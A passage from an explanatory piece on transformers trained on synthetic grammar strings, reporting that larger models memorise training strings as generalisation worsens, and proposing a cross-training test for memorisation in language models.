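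3. The difference, 14.51 bits, is the most that knowledge of the grammar can save on average. Any further saving on familiar strings has to come from remembering which ones were in the training set.

The researchers trained three small transformers on half of the strings. Every combination of A, B, C, D and E symbols was either entirely in the training set or entirely absent from it. At first, the loss on both training and unseen strings fell towards a baseline of 20.93 bits in all three models. In the smallest model, both losses stayed close to that baseline. In the two larger models, the loss on training strings later fell below it, while the loss on unseen strings rose above it. By the end, the medium-sized model gave an unseen string a lower probability than about 88% of training strings, and the largest gave it a lower probability than close to 100% of them.

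Measuring only the training strings would reveal little of this change. The training set contains one million strings, so even a model that had memorized them all would need an average of log₂(10⁶) = 19.93 bits per string, just one bit below the baseline. The number of bits needed for an unseen string has no upper limit, because a model can give it a probability close to zero.

This is the reverse of the order seen in grokking. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. These models trained on 128 strings per step and took about 7,800 steps to go through the training set once, so at first they had few repeated strings to memorise. They were also trained without weight decay, which can remove a memorised solution.

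Nobody can calculate the equivalent of 20.93 bits for English, because that would require the true probability of every sentence. Researchers can compare how well a language model predicts its training text and new text, but a difference may only mean that one of the two is easier to predict. To rule this out, they could train a second model on the new text and test it on the first model's training text. If each model does better on the text it was trained on, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.
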